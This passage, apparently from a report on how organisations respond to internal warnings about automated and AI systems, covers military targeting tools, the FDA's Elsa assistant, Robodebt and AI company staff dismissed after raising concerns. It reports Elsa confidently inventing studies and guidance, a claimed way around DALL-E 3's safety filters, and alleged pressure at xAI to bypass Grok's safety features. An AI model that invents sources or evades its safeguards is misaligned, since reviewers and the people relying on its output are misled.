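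Some of the sources defended parts of the system, so they were not whistleblowers in the usual sense. One said its error rate was acceptable in war when the targets were low-ranking. Another said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. These defenses make their description of the system more credible, since they had less reason to exaggerate its faults.

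The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the account, telling The Guardian that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. A spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended Lavender on 7 April (UPI, 2024). In a longer statement in June, the IDF (2024) called it "completely false" that its tools select targets autonomously, and it kept that claim when it last updated the page on 19 October 2026.

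Much of this reply doesn't address the officers' claims. They said that the humans had become a rubber stamp, not that Lavender worked without them. The army mostly cites its written procedures, but officers can spend 20 seconds on each name even when a rule requires independent checks. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

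The two sides contradict each other on prediction. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a machine that learned the features of known Hamas operatives and ranked other people by similarity. That sounds like prediction, although the lecture may have concerned a different tool. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the reports unless the army gives them access to its systems.

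Anonymity protected the officers' careers and also made a retraction unlikely, because the army had nobody to correct in public and had to dispute the account itself. It also made the officers less credible, and the army stressed in its statement that they were "unidentified sources". Hamilton, by contrast, was publicly identified, so one correction from him was enough to end the story.

### An internal warning that went unread

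On 28 February 2026, during Operation Epic Fury, a US campaign against Iran, American forces bombed a school in the city of Minab. The strike killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren, according to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The school building had once belonged to the military base next door. The Pentagon's preliminary finding was that a fence had separated the building from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016 (Defense One, 2026).

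Years before the strike, an intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site, but the people planning the attack missed the note, partly because their computer systems did not share data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed...* relays this from a Los Angeles Times report. The analyst was not warning about AI and is not known to have been punished, but the case shows that internal reporting can fail even when an employee is willing to speak.

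Reports disagree about how much AI was to blame for the school strike in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites unnamed sources who said the fault was human. The base was a fixed site that the military already knew about, whereas Semafor explains that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Defense One argues that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, let planners move faster than people could validate each step, which could also be true.

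The Decoder reports that the system suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. If a proper check takes half an hour, checking them all would take 500 hours, compared with under six hours at the 20 seconds per target reported for Lavender. The quicker check is more likely to miss an old error in a database.

In May, the Pentagon's AI chief wrote in testimony for the House Armed Services Committee that Epic Fury was validating the department's AI strategy "in real time" (Stanley, 2026). By mid-July the department had still issued no official statement on the strike on the school, according to Opinio Juris. That month, *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians. The cuts may have been unrelated to anyone's complaints, but they left fewer people whose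 job was to raise such concerns.

### The rules on military speech

Three sets of rules shape what American service members can say. (Civilian officials have their own.)

Defense Department policy requires serving personnel to submit official material on military matters for clearance before they release it. Reviewers can object to a passage because it reveals secrets or because it conflicts with government policy. They can clear a script, but not an example that a speaker improvises on stage. It is unclear whether anyone reviewed Hamilton's talk.

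Classification is a harder limit, because revealing classified information can be a crime. The presidential order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but an officer who suspects this has to challenge it through official channels. Weapon test results are often secret, so an officer who has seen a system fail may be unable to describe the failure publicly. If the officer describes a hypothetical failure instead, people are likely to dismiss it as hypothetical.

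The third is the Military Whistleblower Protection Act of 1988, which protects some reports from retaliation. Its coverage depends mainly on who receives them:

- Members of Congress and inspectors general, who are official watchdogs inside government. Nobody may punish a service member for any lawful communication with them, whatever it is about.
- The chain of command, military investigators and certain other designated recipients. Here the member must reasonably believe that the report shows something serious, such as a breach of the law, gross mismanagement or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".
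- The press and the public. The Act gives no protection.

The Act therefore did not cover Hamilton's talk in London, though it would have covered a letter to a senator making the same argument. Joint letters get less protection. In *Brown v. Glines* (1980), the Supreme Court sided with the Air Force against a captain who had circulated a petition to Congress on a base without permission. The Court held that the law then in force protected individual letters to Congress, but not gathering signatures on a base. Open letters like those from AI company staff would be much riskier for soldiers.

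Enforcement also stays mostly inside the military. A service member who suffers retaliation complains to an inspector general, normally within a year, and the service's civilian head decides the remedy. Courts have held that the Act gives no right to sue for damages.

These rules help explain why retired officers are freer to criticise military AI under their own names. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, said that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A serving officer could lawfully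 have told a member of Congress the same thing if the details were not classified.

If the analyst was a service member and the note warning about Minab went up the chain of command, the Act might have prevented a superior from punishing the analyst for it, but the Act does not require anyone to read such a note.

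## Cases in government agencies

On 2 June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines, gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa. Seven weeks later some employees told CNN that Elsa made up studies. The case is a reasonable test of the prediction that agencies respond to warnings according to their political leaders' preferences, because the FDA's political leaders were keen on Elsa. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had said AI would soon help to approve drugs "very, very quickly", according to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*.

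### Elsa and the invented studies

Elsa runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and FDA staff use it to summarise reports, compare drug labels and draft messages. When it launched, RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reported complaints from FDA sources that the agency had "rushed" the tool and was exaggerating its abilities. Two days later, Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* that some employees found it accurate while others got wrong answers.

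CNN spoke to six current and former employees. Three found Elsa helpful for jobs such as meeting notes, and three said it cited studies that don't exist and misrepresented real research. When staff tested it with questions such as how many drugs of a certain class the agency had approved for children, it gave confidently worded wrong answers.

FDA officials had already conceded part of this. In June Jeremy Walsh, the agency's AI chief, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate", or make things up. Walsh then told RAPS that this held only when staff used document libraries and the system forced Elsa to cite them, and that otherwise it could hallucinate like any other language model.

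The agency's reply to CNN was much more hostile. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) quotes Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, as saying "I have not heard those specific concerns" and reports that he said using Elsa was voluntary. Spokespeople for the FDA and its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), said CNN had taken information out of context and called its sources "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used Elsa's current version.

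The point about versions may be partly right, since Walsh had promised updates within 30 days and a former employee might have tried only the first release. But the "disgruntled former employees" label didn't fit everyone. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* attributes the harshest quote, that Elsa "hallucinates confidently", to a current employee. When Gizmodo asked the FDA what CNN had got wrong, the agency didn't answer.

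About a week later, NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* reported an FDA reviewer's account that Elsa had also invented official guidance documents. One was believable enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for it. This time, an HHS spokesperson wrote that language models "inherently hallucinate" and that the FDA had therefore added guardrails, disclaimers and training. In this much better answer, the spokesperson conceded the main claim made by CNN's sources.

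It is unclear how often false material gets past reviewers. Walsh said that about 6,000 staff used Elsa each week and that several people look at the agency's work before it goes out. Suppose each user produces one summary a week and one summary in 50 contains an invented study, for a total of 120 a week. If two people check each summary and each misses one error in ten, about one invented study a week gets through. If both are rushed and each misses half, 30 get through. These rates are made up, but they show why the staff complained about time. CNN's source said that anything you "don't have time to double-check" is unreliable.

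Neither side has provided data that settles the matter. The employees' accounts don't give an error rate and, as published by Gizmodo and NOTUS, don't describe any invented study that affected a drug decision. The FDA could have answered its critics by checking the citations in a few hundred summaries and publishing the result.

### What changed in Elsa afterwards

The FDA expanded Elsa in December 2025 by adding agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and announced that more than 70% of staff used the tool voluntarily (FDA, 2025). Elsa 4.0 followed on 6 May 2026, with web search and direct links to the agency's own data. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that the agency has also replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini.

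Some of these changes may have reduced the number of invented studies. The agency mentioned "frequent modifications" in December, but neither announcement refers to the complaints. In May, the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026) still called the extent of the problem unclear. The main safeguard the FDA describes is that human experts verify everything, which takes time that staff said they lacked. Athni adds that HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and later rehired some, and that sudden cuts could leave too few people to check.

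The response partly fits the prediction. Leaders who liked the project disparaged its critics and pressed on. But they didn't stay silent, and there is no public sign that they punished anyone, though they may not have known whom to punish.

Changes in FDA leadership haven't tested the prediction further. The leaders all served under the same president, so the changes don't show what leaders with other preferences would do. Makary resigned in May 2026, and Walsh has also left. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, found that it was no longer clear who governed AI across the agency, though the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, still called AI a top priority. Diamantas has since resigned too, and HHS has named Sara Brenner as the next acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

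### Robodebt and its averaging rule

Nobody outside the FDA can see what staff told their managers about Elsa. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people on welfare, is much better documented because a Royal Commission investigated it, with the power to force people to testify and hand over documents. The commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the preface and overview of its findings in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

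Robodebt was rule-based automation, not machine learning. Officials chose a fixed rule and a computer applied it:

1. The tax office supplied the amount an employer had paid someone over a period, which could be a whole year.
2. The system compared this with the income the person had declared each fortnight while on benefits. If the figures didn't match, it asked the person to explain online.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's total, the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights.
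4. Wherever this average was higher than the person could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded a debt. It could add a 10% penalty.

Suppose a woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims benefits, correctly declaring an income of zero. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The averaging rule spreads her annual income of $26,000 evenly across the year, so it treats her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing.

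If people can earn $150 a fortnight without losing benefits, and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that (the real rates varied), the system calculates that she was overpaid $425 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, or $5,525 in all. The penalty raises the bill to $6,077.50. She owes nothing, because Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

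Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year by hand and could ask employers for details. The new scheme was to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with minimal human involvement. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have expected the system to apply averaging to most of the rest.

### What staff warned, and who listened

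Officials objected to the robodebt scheme before it existed. The Department of Human Services designed it, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists many of the warnings.

- November 2014. David Mason, an acting director at Social Services, wrote that averaging was "flawed" and didn't accord with the law. The department's own lawyers raised similar doubts.
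- January 2015. Murray Kimber, a manager in the same department, drafted an email which said that neither policy nor legislation supported the proposal. Colleagues later toned it down.
- February and March 2015. A briefing told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet stated that it would not, and left out averaging altogether. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.
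- Early 2016. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to her supervisor and a help desk that staff had to ignore evidence that people owed nothing. She called this "a fraudulent act".
- February 2017. Taylor wrote to the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, who had told staff that the way they calculated debts hadn't changed. Taylor warned Campbell that someone was misleading her.

Senior officials met Taylor and assured her that they were considering her suggestions, according to The Canberra Times. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change, and the scheme continued for more than two years. The scheme affected at least 430,000 people.

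Taylor described herself to Campbell as an employee "who has only ever raised concerns in-house". She first told her story publicly when she gave evidence to the Royal Commission in December 2022. Without the commission, her warnings would have been among the internal reports that never enter the record of cases.

The Royal Commission strongly criticized how officials had handled the warnings. It found remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and "dishonesty and collusion" to keep its weak legal basis hidden. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was struck by how far public servants would go to please ministers who wanted savings. Some staff told the inquiry anonymously that they had felt silenced, and a few of them had left the public service.

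Managers may also have threatened some critics. Melissa Donnelly, who led the public service union, told The Canberra Times that staff were ignored, silenced and in some cases threatened. A union leader has reason to put the complaint strongly, but her account is consistent with the anonymous testimony. There is no sign that anyone punished Taylor. Her managers listened politely and carried on, which convinced her that speaking up was futile.

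Even the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside watchdog that investigates complaints about government, wrongly concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. Wilson herself had emailed concerns about averaging in January 2015. Someone who sees a problem early can end up helping to hide it, perhaps because admitting it later means admitting that it went on for years.

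The anti-corruption body also found that Mark Withnell of Human Services had misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorised the scheme's development. A separate inquiry found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the public service code of conduct 97 times, according to The New Daily's *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report* (2024).

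Political preferences seem to explain only part of how the government treated the warnings. Ministers wanted savings, and the 2015 budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. After the 2022 election, a new government set up the Royal Commission, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accused the previous ministers of ignoring public servants. This looks like the endorsement that the theory predicts after a change of leaders, but it carried little political risk because it embarrassed only the other party. Legal defeat had also already changed the policy under the old government, which stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019 after its most senior legal adviser found that the practice didn't comply with the law.

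Robodebt is relevant to AI because its flaw was easy to demonstrate. Taylor could point to a file showing that a person owed nothing, and anyone could redo the division. A language model's errors are harder for a reviewer to demonstrate, since the model may answer correctly the next time someone asks. If managers can ignore an error that anyone can check with a calculator, a clearer explanation of an AI hazard may not be enough to make them act either. AI errors may be easier to acknowledge, though, because a manager can admit that a chatbot makes mistakes without admitting that the whole programme is illegal.

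The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agency consult frontline staff on new programmes and that managers have a process for answering their feedback. It also recommended that the Department of Social Services finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why it hadn't, so that unwelcome advice couldn't be left in draft indefinitely. For automated decisions, it proposed publishing the rules for independent experts to examine and giving a public body the power to audit them. According to Services Australia, the government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023.

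### Why agency critics stay anonymous

The Elsa critics quoted above all spoke anonymously. Even a reviewer who told RAPS that Elsa seemed accurate asked for anonymity, fearing reprisals. Anonymity is therefore poor evidence that a source is disgruntled. FDA staff had just watched thousands of colleagues lose their jobs, so they may have withheld their names only out of caution.

Anonymity gives less protection in a small team. Government AI safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test companies' models, and only a handful of people may have worked on a given test. A reporter who quotes "an official who tested the model" could reveal the source to every colleague. An institute may also depend on companies for access to unreleased models, so its managers have a reason to discourage public criticism that could lead companies to withdraw that access. Outsiders are probably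 less likely to learn of concerns inside these institutes than inside a large agency such as the FDA.

Insecure jobs at the top can discourage criticism further down. Andrew Podger, a former Australian public service commissioner, told The Canberra Times that department heads used to have permanent posts and now serve five-year terms, which makes them less sure how ministers will take frank advice. Podger thinks their caution spreads to the senior officials below them. In the US, the president chooses the FDA commissioner and can remove them, so a reviewer who criticises a favoured tool also creates a problem for a commissioner who could lose their job over it.

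### What US law protects

The main legal protections for an FDA reviewer who wants to criticise Elsa publicly are the First Amendment, which limits how government employers can punish speech, and the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers most federal civilian employees.

The constitutional test comes from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which the Supreme Court sided with a teacher fired for criticising the school board's spending in a letter to a newspaper. Employees must speak as citizens on a matter of public concern. If they do, FindLaw explains, a court weighs their interest in speaking against the government's interest in "promoting the efficiency of the public services". The reviewer would have a strong argument on public concern, because invented studies could affect the safety of medicines. The agency could argue that the statement disrupted its work or revealed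 confidential information.

The harder condition for First Amendment protection is speaking as a citizen. Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, wrote a memo to his supervisors questioning the basis of a search warrant and said they retaliated. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the US Supreme Court ruled against him because writing such memos was part of his job. Government employees who speak as part of their official duties don't speak as citizens, so the First Amendment doesn't protect them from discipline for what they say.

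Courts would at least apply the *Pickering* balancing test to a newspaper article the reviewer wrote at the weekend, but a memo telling a supervisor that Elsa invented a study in a drug file probably has no constitutional protection. If the First Amendment were the only protection, the reviewer would have more reason to speak publicly than to report the problem internally.

The Whistleblower Protection Act largely corrects this. It covers the same kinds of serious problems as the law for soldiers, such as gross mismanagement or a specific danger to public health. Since 2012 it has also covered reports that employees make as part of their ordinary duties, although people whose main job is investigating wrongdoing must meet a harder test to be protected. Unlike that law, the Act can protect a disclosure to the press, unless the information is classified or a statute specifically forbids disclosing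 it.

The reviewer still has to describe something serious enough to qualify. A complaint that Elsa is clunky would not, and neither would disagreement with the decision to adopt AI, since the Act generally excludes lawful policy choices. A report that Elsa sometimes invents studies is a borderline case, because the agency would reply that people check the output. A reviewer who could show that a false study had survived those checks, or that managers had told staff to skip them, would have a much stronger claim.

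| What the reviewer does | First Amendment | Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an invented study in a work memo | Probably none | Yes, if the danger is serious and specific |
| Describes the same problem in a newspaper, without confidential data | *Pickering* balance | Yes, on the same condition |
| Says publicly that the FDA should not use AI | *Pickering* balance | Probably none |
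| Gives a reporter a company's secret drug data | Weak | Probably none, because a statute forbids it |
| Gives the same data to the department's inspector general | Uncertain, depending on the reviewer's duties | Yes, if the danger is serious and specific |

HHS also has guidelines on media contact, which it says apply to all its employees and cover interviews and internet posts, but not technical articles in professional journals. A reviewer could therefore test Elsa's citations systematically and submit the results to a journal without being subject to those guidelines, though other publication rules might apply.

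If the agency punishes the reviewer, the Act makes the reviewer's case easier to win than an ordinary lawsuit. The reviewer has to show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. Suspicious timing can be enough to show this if the manager knew about the disclosure. The agency then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. The claim normally starts with a complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency, and can go on to an administrative board. Political appointees in policy-making posts can't use this route, so the senior officials who know most about why an agency adopted an AI tool may have the least protection if they criticise it.

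## Reprimands and dismissals at AI companies from 2020 to mid-2026

The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a researcher at Google or OpenAI can't invoke it against their employer. Most American companies can also dismiss staff for no reason, or for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Between December 2020 and January 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI parted with five people who had raised concerns about AI or about the treatment of a colleague, and Microsoft told a sixth person to delete a public post. None of these companies has said publicly that it acted because of the concerns.

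### Timnit Gebru at Google

Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and six co-authors warned in a paper that training large language models uses a lot of energy, that the models learn racist and sexist language from text collected from the internet, and that their fluent output can fool people into thinking the models understand what they write. Google already used a language model in its search engine, so the criticism applied to its main product.

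Gebru used the normal channel for a researcher, internal review followed by submission to a conference. Google approved the submission in October. On 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president in the research division, gave her about a week to either withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru says managers wouldn't let her see the criticisms in writing and only offered to read them to her from a confidential document.

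She replied that she would remove her name if Google told her who had objected and agreed to a more open process for future papers. Otherwise, she wrote, she would set a date to leave after her holiday. On 1 December she also emailed an internal list for women and their allies, complaining that the company's diversity work achieved nothing and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about it. Google ended her employment the next day.

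Kacholia said that Google accepted Gebru's resignation and was bringing it forward because the email to the list was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Jeff Dean, the head of research, wrote to staff that the paper had reached reviewers one day before the conference deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru says that she never resigned and that Google fired her. Google insisted that she had resigned (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*).

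No court has examined the dispute, but the newsletter Platformer published Gebru's email to the list and Dean's to his staff, and the two sides mostly agree on the order of events. The argument over the word "resigned" matters less than it seems to, because Gebru had offered to negotiate a departure date some weeks away and Google made her departure effective immediately.

Google's complaints about the paper are harder to accept as the whole explanation. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review. Gebru's colleagues said that many papers reached reviewers just before a deadline. Dean may have been right that the paper left out relevant research, but a gap like that usually leads to a request for revisions. The paper passed the conference's review and appeared in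 March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, with a note that an employer had made some of its seven authors remove their names.

Gebru had said little in public before she lost her job. Shortly beforehand, she had asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on whistleblower-style protection for AI ethics researchers, but she did not mention the paper. The full story came out only after Google had acted, and more than 2,600 Google employees then signed a letter supporting her. The dispute also brought the paper far more attention.

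### Margaret Mitchell at Google

Mitchell led the ethics team with Gebru and co-wrote the paper, whose published version lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". After December she mainly criticised the company rather than language models. She wrote a document saying that racism and sexism at Google were at the root of Gebru's dismissal, and pinned a link to it on her Twitter page. Unlike Gebru, she had criticised Google openly before it took any action against her.

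In January 2021 Mitchell used a program to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru, and Google locked her out of its network. The company said its security software had detected her removing large amounts of data and had automatically suspended her access. It fired her five weeks later, on 19 February. Kahn quotes its statement that she had taken "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees", in breach of its code of conduct and security policies. Mitchell's union, the Alphabet Workers Union, had said at the time of the suspension that it was worried about retaliation.

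Both sides agree that Margaret Mitchell searched the emails, but they disagree about whether Google would have fired another employee for the same thing. Software suspended her automatically, which helps Google's case because nobody needed to be looking for an excuse. But people decided to dismiss her, and they knew that she was a prominent critic. Google hasn't published its investigation, so outsiders can't tell how much she copied or whether all of it related to Timnit Gebru.

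In the same week, Google also put its scattered AI ethics teams under one executive, Marian Croak. On the day it dismissed Mitchell, its head of research conceded part of her complaint, telling staff that the company should have handled Gebru's case "with more sensitivity". Samy Bengio, who had managed both women and had said publicly that Gebru's dismissal stunned him, resigned in April.

### Shane Jones at Microsoft

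Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, didn't work on image generators but tested them in his spare time. In early December 2023 he found what he believed was a way around the safety filters of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that Microsoft used in its own products. He reported it to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI, and he did. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3 until the company fixed the problem.

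Jones told his managers about the letter. By his account, his direct manager soon called to say that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted immediately and would explain why by email. He deleted it but says he never received the explanation. At the end of January, shortly after fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online, he wrote about all this to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington state.

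Microsoft didn't publicly say that Jones had broken a rule. It said it had advised him to use its internal channels so that it could test his findings before he made them public, and that one of its senior product leaders had passed the findings to OpenAI. Both companies also said his technique didn't get past their safety filters, which directly contradicts his account. Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute.

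Jones's broader concern was better supported. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board about violent and sexualised pictures from Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator. CNBC reporters got similar pictures when they entered similar requests. Within days, Microsoft had blocked some of the phrases that produced them.

There is no public sign that Microsoft dismissed or formally reprimanded Jones, so his case is better described as a retraction under pressure than as discipline. Unusually for a retraction, it corrected nothing. Readers who had seen the letter on LinkedIn found it gone and didn't know whether he had changed his mind. The order to delete it also backfired, because Jones could complain in his letter to Congress about Microsoft's order as well as the image generator.

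### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments from stealing its models or the methods behind them. He shared it with colleagues and some managers, and after a serious security incident he also sent it to members of the board.

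Most of what is known about what happened next comes from Aschenbrenner's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, two months after his dismissal. He said that human resources gave him a formal warning for taking the memo to the board. Later, he said, a company lawyer questioned him about his views on AI progress and government involvement, and about whether he and his team were loyal to the company.

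OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was a leak. He acknowledged sending a document about preparing for advanced AI to three outside researchers for comment, but said this was normal at OpenAI at the time and that he had removed anything sensitive first. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought this absurd because OpenAI had publicly set its superalignment team a four-year deadline when it announced the team in 2023. He said the company also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation.

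In the interview, Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than just warning him, because of the memo. If so, the leak was one reason for the firing but not the only one. OpenAI denied his account, saying that the security concerns he raised, including with the board, did not lead to his departure. No court ruling or published document shows which account is right, but a written record of the dismissal meeting probably would.

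In July 2024 The New York Times confirmed that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and read staff discussions about the company's technology, but did not reach the systems that held its models. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public. The break-in shows that Aschenbrenner had grounds to worry about security, but it doesn't show why he lost his job, since he could have been right about security and still have broken a confidentiality rule.

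### Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI

In early January 2026, OpenAI fired Beiermeister, the vice-president who led its product policy team, which wrote rules for how people may use its products. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations, and had raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. As far as has been reported, she raised these objections only inside the company. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firing in February, and Tech Brew's *One exit after another* relays its findings.

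OpenAI reportedly dismissed Beiermeister for alleged sexual discrimination against a colleague. She told the Journal that the allegation was completely false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

There is very little other evidence available. Tech Brew remarks that the dismissal "just happens" to have come right after Beiermeister's objections, which hints at retaliation but offers no evidence beyond the timing. The complaint, the investigation and the findings are all private. OpenAI has a decent reason to keep them private, because publishing them would expose both her and the colleague who complained.

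Gebru's email, Mitchell's search and Aschenbrenner's document all had some connection with the concerns they had raised, so outsiders can at least ask whether the company was treating criticism as misconduct. The allegation against Beiermeister is unrelated to adult mode, which makes it a more complete defence if it is true and a more damaging invention if it is false. Outsiders have no good basis for judging whether it is true.

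### Devin Kim at xAI

Kim joined Elon Musk's xAI in 2024 and within months had a leading role in building the systems that trained Grok. He says he repeatedly warned that Grok could discriminate against people, spread misinformation and help someone make dangerous weapons. According to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he took these complaints to his supervisors and was preparing to present them to the company's leaders.

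The presentation never took place. Kim says that Jimmy Ba, his supervisor and a co-founder of xAI, abruptly fired him just before it, in September 2025. On 9 June 2026, Kim sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in California state court in Santa Clara County for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) gives some details of the complaint. Kim says that Musk expected proper testing and that Ba ignored this. Kim does not accuse Musk of opposing safety work.

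That is a clever way to put the case, and it may also be true. If Ba was defying the owner's instructions, a presentation to the leadership would have exposed him, so he would have had a personal motive to stop it. Ba left xAI in February 2026, so the company may have less interest in defending him. His messages from September 2025 should still be among the most useful evidence.

xAI has given no public reason for the dismissal. Neither it nor SpaceX immediately answered Reuters' questions about the suit. On 16 October 2026 the New York City Council, which had subpoenaed the company after it missed an earlier hearing, questioned one of its government affairs managers, Gabriela Castillo Madrid. She testified under oath that she knew nothing of Kim's dismissal or his allegations, as BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports. Julie Menin, the council's speaker,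 told journalists that she believed this was a lie.

Menin may be wrong, since someone who handles government relations wouldn't necessarily know why an engineer left before the dispute reached the courts. But the suit had been international news for four months and Kim was appearing at the same hearing, so it is strange that nobody had briefed her. A company facing a lawsuit also has a practical reason to say nothing, because it would have to stick to any public explanation in court.

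Kim told the council that only three of xAI's 200 technical staff had worked on training Grok to be safe. According to *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026), he also testified that his boss, Ba, had called safety work useless because AI "will kill us all anyway", and that the company had pressed him to bypass safety features. The staffing figure should be fairly easy to check against company records, but the remark will be harder to prove unless somebody else heard it or Ba wrote down something similar.

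The suit still appears to be open, since Kang described it two days after the hearing without mentioning a ruling or settlement. Kim's claims remain allegations, although he repeated some of them at a public hearing. The company could also point out that he sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock market launch, which was expected to raise about $75 billion, according to Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026). That timing would have increased the pressure on SpaceX to settle, but it has no bearing on why Ba fired him nine months earlier.

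### What the companies said, and who had gone public

| Person | Company's stated ground | Had they gone public first? |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru | A resignation, brought forward because of her email to colleagues | Not about the paper |
| Mitchell | Taking confidential documents and colleagues' data | Yes, about Gebru's treatment |
| Jones | None that he received; Microsoft later pointed to its internal channels | Yes, in the post he deleted |
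| Aschenbrenner | Sharing confidential information with outsiders | No |
| Beiermeister | Discrimination against a colleague | No |
| Kim | None made public | No |

Whenever a company gave a reason for ending someone's employment, it cited conduct or confidentiality. OpenAI did the same when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. This pattern does little to show whether the reasons were genuine, because employers tend to cite misconduct whether or not they are retaliating.

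As the last column shows, four of the six had not publicly described their concern when the company acted. They had told managers, written a paper for internal review or gone to the board, which is what most companies say they want. The public dispute came afterwards, in a tweet, an interview, a newspaper report or a lawsuit. The headline "Whistleblower fired" is misleading for these cases if it suggests that going to the press caused the dismissal.

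Colleagues therefore can't assume that avoiding journalists will keep them safe. Aschenbrenner's account is the most discouraging, because he says his employer warned him for writing to its own board. But the four cases don't show how often internal reports end badly, because reports that managers acted on rarely become public.

The cases also only partly fit the theory. A company should hesitate to lose people it can't easily replace, but Google fired two of the best-known researchers in their field within three months. Perhaps Google thought it could replace them, or cared more about managers' authority than about keeping them. It may also have underestimated how many people would notice.

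### Testing the stated grounds for pretext

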